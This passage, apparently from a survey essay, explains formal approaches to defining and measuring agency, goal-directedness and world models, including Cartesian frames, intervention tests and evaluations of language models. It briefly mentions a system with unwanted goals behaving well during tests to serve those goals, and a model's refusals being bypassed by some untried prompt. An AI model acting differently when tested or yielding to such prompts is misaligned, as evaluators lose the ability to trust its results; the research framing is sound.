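Now let Alice alone be the agent, with Bob as part of her environment. Each votes, and they order pizza if either votes for it.

| | Open, Bob votes pizza | Open, Bob votes home | Closed, Bob votes pizza | Closed, Bob votes home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice votes pizza | Pizza | Pizza | Home | Home |
| Alice votes home | Pizza | Home | Home | Home |

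Alice cannot ensure a meal at home, because Bob may vote for pizza while the restaurant is open. Alice and Bob together could ensure it. The two cases differ only in which choices the modeller assigns to the agent. Alice is a subagent of the pair, in a sense that Garrabrant defines using frames. Similarly, every employee of a firm may truthfully say that they could not have prevented a decision that the firm could have prevented. The voting rule also matters, since Alice could ensure a meal at home by herself if ordering needed both votes.

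The last two columns of the table are identical, since Bob's vote makes no difference when the restaurant is closed. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat frames as equivalent if they differ only by such duplicates. Two options are duplicates if they lead to the same world in every environment, and two states of the environment are duplicates if they lead to the same world whichever option the agent chooses. Keeping only one copy of each gives what they call the biextensional collapse of the frame. Alice's frame collapses to three columns. If a frame for the couple lists all four combinations of votes, three of its rows are identical, because any vote for pizza produces an order. That frame collapses to the first table.

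This rule stops a modeller from making an agent look more powerful by giving one option several names. Listing "order by phone" and "order online" as separate options adds nothing unless the description of each world includes how the order was placed.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

Whether two options are duplicates therefore depends on how detailed the worlds are. To make a description coarser, the modeller replaces each world in the table with a less detailed one. Rows that differed may become identical, so the agent can lose options. It can also gain observations, as *Functors and Coarse Worlds* shows with an AI that has to say whether a number is prime.

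The AI can work out whether the number is prime and then answer correctly or incorrectly, and either way the work makes it hot. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, and either stay cool or waste energy and become hot. If the worlds include temperature, these are six different options, and the AI cannot observe whether the number is prime. To do so, it would need an option that matches the cool "prime" when the number is prime and the cool "not prime" when it isn't, but it can't be reliably right without heating up. If the worlds leave out temperature, only four different options remain. Working out the answer and giving it correctly then matches "prime" when the number is prime and "not prime" when it isn't, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime.

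A coarse description can also make a system count as observing something it hasn't found out. Suppose the takeaway worlds record the meal and whether the restaurant is open, but not whether the couple tried to order. The two entries under "closed" are then identical, so the couple's choice has no effect when the restaurant is closed. They therefore count as observing whether it is open, even if they never check. A modeller needs separate evidence to show that a system has a sensor.

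There is no unique way to turn a coarse description into a finer one, because many detailed worlds fit each coarse one. In Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, the agent keeps its existing options and the environment determines the added details. If the modeller thinks the agent chooses some of those details, they have to add the options for those choices themselves.

### Where the options come from

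The mathematics of frames doesn't determine what belongs in $A$. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes as its "most fundamental building block that an agent can freely choose" among available actions. A modeller can therefore give a boulder the options of rolling left and rolling right. Swapping the rows and columns of the first table gives an equally valid frame in which the restaurant is the agent and can ensure that Alice and Bob eat at home.

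If the modeller includes only what actually happened, $A$ has one member. Such an agent controls nothing and, since it has no two options that differ, trivially observes everything. The laws of physics also determine what would follow from other starting states, or at least how likely each result would be. Given a boundary, a modeller could therefore in principle combine every state of the inside with every state of the outside and calculate the resulting worlds. But most rows of that table would describe things like a cell with a torn membrane or different genes, which are not options the cell had. The modeller still has to choose the rows before using the laws to fill in the table.

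**Options as interventions.** One approach is to pick a variable in a causal graph as the action and treat each value it could be set to as an option. The modeller then intervenes on that variable to find out what would follow, for example by forcing the motor of *E. coli* to turn clockwise whatever the receptors detect. Experiments can check the result and provide data on combinations that are rare in nature, such as a cell that tumbles constantly while swimming towards food.

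But an intervention shows what somebody else can make a system do, because it bypasses the mechanism that is supposed to be choosing. I think this is the most serious objection to the approach. An experimenter might force a tumble in a mutant without CheY, which has no way of starting one itself, and a crane can roll a boulder in either direction. A modeller can exclude the boulder by counting a variable as a decision only if the system would set it differently when the variable's consequences changed. That test still needs a list of values the variable could take.

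A causal graph also needs a list of variables, and Garrabrant argues that Pearl's framework doesn't handle a variable well when the graph also includes a coarser version of it. If "the motor turns clockwise" and "the cell tumbles" describe one event at two levels of detail, nobody can set one without affecting the other. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he describes an agent's model of what will happen as something like an abstract version of the actual future. A graph of an agent that plans would therefore contain this kind of pair, the actual future and the agent's model of it.

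If the system is a computer program, a modeller can treat its possible outputs as its options and list them before running it. A chess program returns a legal move, so every legal move is an option until the calculation selects one. The modeller can therefore describe a deterministic machine as having options without anyone intervening to change it.

The output of a fixed program on a fixed input is a mathematical fact. If the program returns 5, then "it returns 10" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5", so reasoning from it has the same problem as the proof about the five-dollar bill. The modeller needs a rule for what else would change if the output were different, such as whether an identical program elsewhere would also return 10. Running an edited copy doesn't provide this rule, because the edited copy is a different program and editing it is an intervention.

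Cartesian frames don't remove this difficulty, since they assume a set of possible worlds that includes unrealised ones. In *Category-theory-first approaches*, Garrabrant says that connecting frames with logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that calculation alone could settle, is a major open problem. He considers an agent that receives a proof of what it will do and then has to choose, although its choice helps determine whether it receives the proof. He suspects that some details of the proof are not true inputs to the agent, and that the agent's decision about how to respond to such a proof comes "earlier" than the proof in some logical sense, which he doesn't define precisely.

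**Options as the modeller's ignorance.** On a third view, a system could have done whatever the modeller's description leaves open. *Coarse graining via adjoint functors* mentions that a deterministic system can become non-deterministic under a coarser description. For example, a cell might have an internal clock that makes it tumble at every third step. Someone who can see the clock always knows what the cell will do next, but someone who sees only that it is running has to allow for both a run and a tumble. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* leans towards this view in describing the world as one enormous static object, parts of which look like functions from choices to results at some levels of description.

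However, the modeller's ignorance is too weak a test of whether a system has options. A modeller who can't predict which way a boulder will roll would have to give it two options, and *E. coli* would lose options whenever biochemists learned more about it. Ignorance also doesn't separate what an action causes from what it indicates. Because *E. coli* tumbles more often when attractant is falling, a tumble is evidence that attractant is falling, although it didn't cause the fall. A frame also needs a world for every pairing of an option with an environment, and the worlds the modeller considers possible may not include them all.

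A workable compromise is to count a behaviour as an option only if the system's own machinery produces it in some circumstances, and then to use interventions to find out what the behaviour would lead to in other circumstances. Running and tumbling are both options for an ordinary *E. coli*, but tumbling isn't an option for the mutant without CheY. The modeller still has to decide which circumstances count. Suppose a language model has refused a thousand differently worded requests for instructions to make a poison. Complying was never an option if only those thousand prompts count, but it was if every possible prompt counts and even one untried prompt would get the model to comply.

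## Testing whether a system is an agent

A modeller who has chosen a boundary and a list of options can describe even a falling stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, we predict it from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing anything about its circuits. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it believes and wants, and expect it to act accordingly.

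*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "switch on the heating when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the intentional one, "keep the room near the set temperature". For a strong game-playing program, the intentional description is much simpler. For example, the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

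Dennett's criterion doesn't specify how to measure usefulness, but researchers have since turned it, or similar ideas, into concrete tests.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a record of inputs and outputs. A device follows a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve a goal. The modeller supplies the record, a class of possible devices, a list of possible goals and a model of the environment. If each explanation starts with a probability of ½, Bayes' rule gives

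$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities of the observed outputs under the agent and device models.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals is to reach one of the balloons. The agent model computes the best moves for each goal and assumes that the triangle makes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is unknown, the model averages the probability of the observed moves over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If the triangle makes ten moves and each is the only best move for reaching the red balloon, the average is $\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^{10}\,d\varepsilon=1/11$. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so $M_g$ is about 1/44, or 0.023, provided the moves fit the other goals badly.

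The device model lets each move depend only on the context, which consists of the previous move and whatever is in the cell ahead. It has to learn from the record how likely each of the four moves is in each context. If context $c$ occurs $T_c$ times and move $i$ follows it $T_{c,i}$ times, then

$$M_d=\prod_c \frac{3!\;\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}.$$

Suppose all ten moves were the same and happened in the same context. Then $M_d=3!\cdot 10!/13!$, or about 0.0035, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is $0.023/(0.023+0.0035)$, or about 0.87. If the ten contexts all differed, each would contribute a factor of ¼, so $M_d$ would be about one in a million and the probability of "agent" would be nearly 1. A goal explains the moves better in that case because a device would need a separate rule for each step.

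The results for longer records are mostly as expected. The two middle columns give the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Nearly 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Nearly 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
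| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Nearly 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Nearly 1 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The triangle that changes direction counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal in that case. With a single fixed goal, the agent model scores 92.1, which is worse than the device model. Neither model fits the random moves well, but the calculation has to divide the probability between them because it includes no third option. The agent model might fit the wall-follower better if "avoid walls" were on the list of goals.

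This test wrongly classifies a puck sliding along an empty corridor towards a balloon as an agent. The puck always makes the same move in the same context, so the formulas give a probability of 0.87 that it is an agent after ten moves and 0.998 after a hundred. This happens because the agent model only has to pick one goal out of four, whereas the device model has to learn from scratch how the puck moves. If the modeller had given half of the device model's prior weight to the rule "always keep going", the probability that the puck is an agent would be about 0.04 after ten moves.

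Orseau and colleagues also consider replacing the hand-picked devices with all computable ones, weighted by program length as in AIXI. But some of those programs simulate agents, so a device description is never much longer than an agent description. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but it can make everything look like an agent, because the agent model is not penalised for the computation that planning requires. To compensate, they suggest penalising agents more heavily, for example by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on the observer's prior assumptions, which is why Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective.

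### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this comparison uses only what a system actually did. A rock can be exactly the right size to stop the water in a pipe, but only by accident. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe. A firm does count as one, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

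Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the squares are icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75\cdot 0.9+0.25\cdot 0.1=0.70$. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability $0.75\cdot 0.1+0.25\cdot 0.9=0.30$, and choosing left with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned of the change will switch to left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice starts sending it the wrong way three times out of four. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, it should keep choosing right.

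Kenton and colleagues represent these experiments by adding mechanism nodes to the causal graph. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism node that represents how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. Pushing the mouse to the left on one occasion is an intervention on an ordinary variable. Changing the ice on every trial, so that the mouse can learn about it, is an intervention on a mechanism. The experimenter finds the arrows in the graph by varying one node and checking whether another responds while the rest are held fixed.

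The mouse's policy responds both to the ice and to the location of the cheese, but only the cheese is its goal. To show this, the experimenter can make the cheese equally easy to get from every position. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, whereas one that likes being in the right-hand square for its own sake will continue. The experimenter must also check that the mouse adapts because of its choice's consequences. If the choice no longer affects where the mouse ends up, its policy should stop responding to the location of the cheese. When a response passes both checks, the procedure labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as a source of utility.

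This approach can reveal influence that a simpler analysis misses. Suppose a company worries that its recommendation system will push users towards extreme views because such users' clicks are easier to predict, so it rewards the system for clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions instead of actual clicks. This design counted as safe in an earlier analysis based on an ordinary graph. But if the company built its user model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, and hence the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system could then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

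A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. A policy produced by reinforcement learning usually fails once training has stopped, but passes if the system includes the training. A single *E. coli* fails because it would keep following its old rule if an experimenter reversed the effect of its tumbles, though its lineage might adapt over many generations. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

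A language model with fixed weights can pass or fail the test depending on whether its boundary includes the prompt. Suppose the prompt explains that two commands have swapped effects, and the model then uses them correctly. The explanation has changed the policy of the weights and prompt together, but not the policy of the weights alone.

The test can also miss an agent that doesn't know about the change. Someone who hasn't heard that the lift's buttons have new functions will keep pressing the old one, just as a device would. The change may also be too small to affect the best choice. If the probability of cheese on the right drops only from 0.9 to 0.8, even a perfect agent will still go right. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct graph, but they assume that every agent learns of each change and then chooses optimally in every situation. Those assumptions are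 easier to satisfy in a software simulation than with animals. The absence of a response is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't an agent, unless the experimenter can show that it had a chance to learn.

### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

The intervention test gives a yes-or-no answer, but systems can pursue goals more or less consistently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum-entropy goal-directedness as how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random. The modeller supplies the decisions, the utility function and a way of running different policies in the environment.

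The prediction has to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, the modeller takes the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single choice $d$ in situation $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

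With $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ rises the best option becomes more likely. If there are $n$ options, the score of the observed policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right].$$

Suppose a mouse chooses between an action worth 1 and one worth 0, and picks the rewarded action nine times in ten. The best-fitting prediction also gives that action a probability of 0.9, which requires $\beta=\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices, in bits, is $0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1$, or about −0.47. Random guessing gives −1, and the score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always picks the rewarded action scores 1 bit, and one that picks it half the time scores 0. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting $\beta$ is then ten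 times smaller. Scores add up over several decisions, so a larger task allows a higher score.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero if the system's decisions cannot affect the utility. They also extended the measure to unknown utility functions by searching a class of them for the one that best predicts the system's decisions. In a small simulated world with a cliff and a goal square, the score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. When they enlarged the goal to as many as four squares, the score of an optimal policy for that goal also fell, because more policies do well on an easier task. The score with an unknown utility function stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed strongly directed at those in particular.

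This measure can give misleading results because it depends on the situations in which the system is tested. A machine that always moves to the right scores the full 1 bit if the cheese is always on the right, but 0 if the cheese is equally often on either side, because it then gets the cheese only half the time. The score covers behaviour only in the situations a system encounters. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

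The score also depends on which outcomes the modeller considers. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its goal can be to take the actions it takes, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes isn't very informative. A mouse that consistently avoids cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable. A modeller could make scores for avoidance negative to distinguish the two.

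Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also object that a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random if the maze contains no cheese, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whatever it does. The measure gives zero in the first case, and also in the second if every move has the same utility. Zero is then the only possible score, so it means that the situation provides no evidence about whether the mouse has a goal, not that it has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues also interpret a low score this way.

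Other objections by Rajcic and Søgaard are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and the modeller must decide which of these to test. A second mouse causes more trouble, because the measure assumes a single agent in an environment without goals. If the two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute and tests it in toy environments. The measure is based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that each reward only a few states.

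### What tests on language models have found

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use of abilities}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

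In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks it is given. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with an error of about 10% each time. The researchers first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the full task. With four blocks, picking two at random gives an average of 15 centimetres, and picking the tallest two gives 17. The score is the model's actual improvement over random picking divided by the improvement its measuring ability would allow. If that ability would allow an average of 16.8 and its towers average 16.2, its score is $1.2/1.8$, or about 0.67.

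In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others that involved dividing blocks between two towers. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short in the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

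The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about each model. This order differed from their ranking by performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Its developers may have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and either aim would compete with careful measuring. The method also assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. Because all eight models date from early 2025 or before, the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

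In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on reaching a goal square in a grid. The model chose more non-optimal moves when the grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

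Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model collected it in only 17% of runs. They did not design this as a version of Kenton and colleagues' test, but it works like one, because the model's behaviour changed when the key's effect on the world changed. But the adaptation was incomplete. Without the door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

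Most of those moves went in one direction, but someone who scored only progress towards the goal square would treat them as random errors. The moves might come from a habit of treating keys as useful or from something more like a second goal, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with unwanted goals could behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals. They conclude that researchers also need to examine what a model represents internally.

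### Whether agency depends on the observer

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can be tested for agency only relative to a reference frame. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a choice the observer has to make.

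For the boundary, they cite Jiang's results and the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one could count as part of the person or part of their surroundings. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something is the source of its own actions depends on the variables in the causal graph. In one of their examples, a learning program contains an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts their rewards. The intervention test finds two agents if the graph includes the critic's predictions, and one if it leaves them out.

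An observer also needs some principle for excluding goals that a system fits trivially. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A working thermostat adapts if any response to temperature is enough, but not if its rule for responding has to change.

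Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary. They present their argument as philosophical and don't formally define a frame or give a proof. Rajcic and Søgaard use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. This does not make velocity arbitrary, because we can measure it once we choose a frame. A simple rule converts velocities from one frame to another, and whether two trains will collide is the same in every frame.

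Agency resembles velocity in the first of these respects. If we fix the variables, the goal and the range of situations, experiments determine whether the mouse switches sides and how many bits it scores. The resemblance is weaker in the other two. Some quantities, such as the average return of a fixed policy, are the same wherever we draw the boundary. But nobody has found a general rule for converting a verdict on whether a thermostat is an agent into a verdict on whether the thermostat and its designers together are one.

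Some frames for agency are also better than others. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a toy model in which a fixed schedule outside the system determines its moves. If a modeller mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice, the system appears to have 1 bit of control over its surroundings. Treating the schedule as external reduces this to 0. The first frame is an error, not just another point of view, because it represents the system as controlling something it doesn't. Abel and colleagues suggest, in the spirit of Dennett, that frames could be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power, but they leave the question open. This principle would rule out many frames but would not always leave only one, because observers differ in what they know and can calculate.

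A claim that something is an agent is incomplete without its frame, though calling it arbitrary is too strong. It also helps to check how much the verdict depends on the frame. A person who learns that their actions have new effects will usually adapt, whether or not we count their upbringing as part of the system. A thermostat adapts to such changes only if we count its designers as part of the system.

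## Inferring a world model from what a system can do

A system can pass a test for agency even if we don't know what is inside it. The world model is one of the internal components covered by MacDermott's question, and researchers have tried to infer it from behaviour alone. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a world model, because a robot can keep looking at the world instead of consulting a copy of it. But according to several theorems, some kinds of success are impossible without one. The theorems differ in how much success they require and in what counts as a model.

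### Arguments from selection

Evolution, training and markets tend to keep systems that do well by some standard and discard the rest. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposes using this to predict what is inside the systems that survive. If every system without a certain part does worse than some system that has it, we should expect selection to produce systems with that part.

The toy bacterium from the beginning shows how such an argument works. Suppose the cell can sense the present concentration of sugar but remembers nothing. It can't tell whether it is heading up or down the gradient, so it has to tumble equally often in both cases. It spends half its time heading each way and gets an average reward of 0. A cell that remembers the previous concentration can tumble when the concentration falls and run when it rises. It eventually heads up the gradient permanently and gets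 a reward of 1 per step. Selection should therefore favour memory. But this is no reason to expect a world model, since the cell never has to predict what would happen if it tumbled.

According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, these theorems typically assume some parts of an agent and derive others. The argument here assumed a sensor and two actions and derived a memory. One of Wentworth's examples starts from agents with an internal state and concludes that they may pursue several utility functions at once, never passing up a change that would raise one without lowering another. *Selection Theorems* acknowledges that this result leaves open whether the agents have world models.

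The inference from "does worse" to "won't be selected" also holds only if all else is equal. A memory takes energy to maintain, and a lineage of cells may never have the mutations needed to build one. A selection theorem describes the systems that would win, but doesn't show that a real process will produce them.

### Good regulators and internal models

In 1970 Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

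Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than its title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a good regulator always responds in the same way to the same state. Conant and Ashby call the rule that assigns a response to each state a model, although it could assign the same response to every state. For instance, a closed valve is a perfect regulator of the water level in a tank, since it keeps the level constant whatever the pressure in the supply pipe, but nobody could learn anything about the pressure by examining the valve.

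The proof also applies only to good regulators that are not, in Conant and Ashby's phrase, "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. If two responses lead to the same outcome, a regulator that chooses randomly between them does just as well as one that follows a fixed rule, but the proof doesn't cover it.

A more substantial result is the internal model principle of control theory, which concerns a controller that acts on a machine, called the plant, to cancel disturbances from an environment. For example, a ship's stabiliser might have to counter a regular swell that pushes the ship to the left, pauses, pushes it to the right and pauses again. If the stabiliser keeps the ship perfectly level, the ship's tilt carries no information about what the waves will do next. The stabiliser still has to produce the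 right counter-push at each step, so it must run through a matching internal cycle. This cycle needs four states, because a different push follows each of the two pauses.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a standard version of the principle:

- The environment affects the plant, but nothing affects the environment.
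- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches a set of target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller's internal changes no longer depend on the plant.
- Each state of the environment then occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

It follows that the controller is a simplified copy of the environment and that the two move in step. Baltieri and colleagues consider the last assumption hard to justify in practice. Without it, one can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The assumption that the controller stops responding to the plant is also strong, because it fails for any controller that must keep correcting for noise, such as one that holds a room's temperature within a few degrees of a set point.

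Biologists have applied the principle to how bacteria adapt. In *E. coli*, methyl groups cancel the effect of a steady concentration. If these groups are an internal model, they are a very simple model of a constant concentration.

### Either-or questions

Richens and colleagues consider systems that can pursue many different goals on request, unlike a stabiliser or a bacterium, which each have one fixed task. They prove that such a system's choices reveal how its environment works.

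The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has at least two actions and a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see, and any state can be reached from any other. A world model is a set of estimates, with bounded error, of the probabilities $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another.

The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of these simple goals, or choices between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

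Suppose a modeller wants to find out from a robot's behaviour how often a sticking door opens when pushed. The modeller tells the robot to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its first turn amounts to a bet on whether the door will open more than $k$ times.

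If the door opens with probability 0.7, the chance of at most six openings in ten is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect robot therefore turns right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The modeller asks the question for each $k$, sees the robot switch at 7, and estimates the probability as 7/10.

The estimate is less precise if the robot is less competent. With $\delta=0.5$, the robot may choose the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch only at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

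These goals have a depth of 21, because the first turn is one sub-goal and each push adds two, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. In general, $N$ trials require a depth of $2N+1$. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.0105 at a depth of 5,001. Even if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one ($\delta=0.9$), the error is at most about 0.032 at a depth of 5,001. For agents with a small $\delta$, the error shrinks faster with depth than this formula implies.

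The bound is much less informative about rare events. If $P=0.001$, then at a depth of 51 with $\delta=0.1$ the bound allows an error of about 0.007, seven times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still be competent by this standard.

The result also depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next state can always choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. If every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the choices are compatible with any probabilities. Even when the effects differ, someone who wants a door to open at the next push needs to know only which door is most likely to open, not how likely it is to open.

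### What the experiment adds

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then asked the agents either-or questions of various depths and compared the probabilities recovered from the agents' choices with the true ones. The table gives the average error over ten agents.

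| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking questions beyond a depth of 50 hardly reduces the error, because most of what remains comes from the agent itself. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well.

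However, these agents planned with an explicit world model, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment is good evidence that the questions can recover a model that an agent plans with. Only the theorem supports the claim that networks trained without an explicit model acquire one.

If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs rather than the facts, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. For example, a modeller could find out that a robot overestimates how often a door opens. The procedure needs only the robot's choices, so it works even if the robot's weights are secret. But it can miss knowledge that the agent has and doesn't use well. A robot that knows how often each door opens may still place poor bets because it plans badly.

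The recovered model also leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose a lamp and a fan always start at the same step. An agent can plan without knowing whether the lamp's circuit starts the fan or the other way round, because the probabilities are the same either way. The difference matters only if somebody cuts the connection. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to changed environments, the ability that Kenton and colleagues use to detect agents, therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

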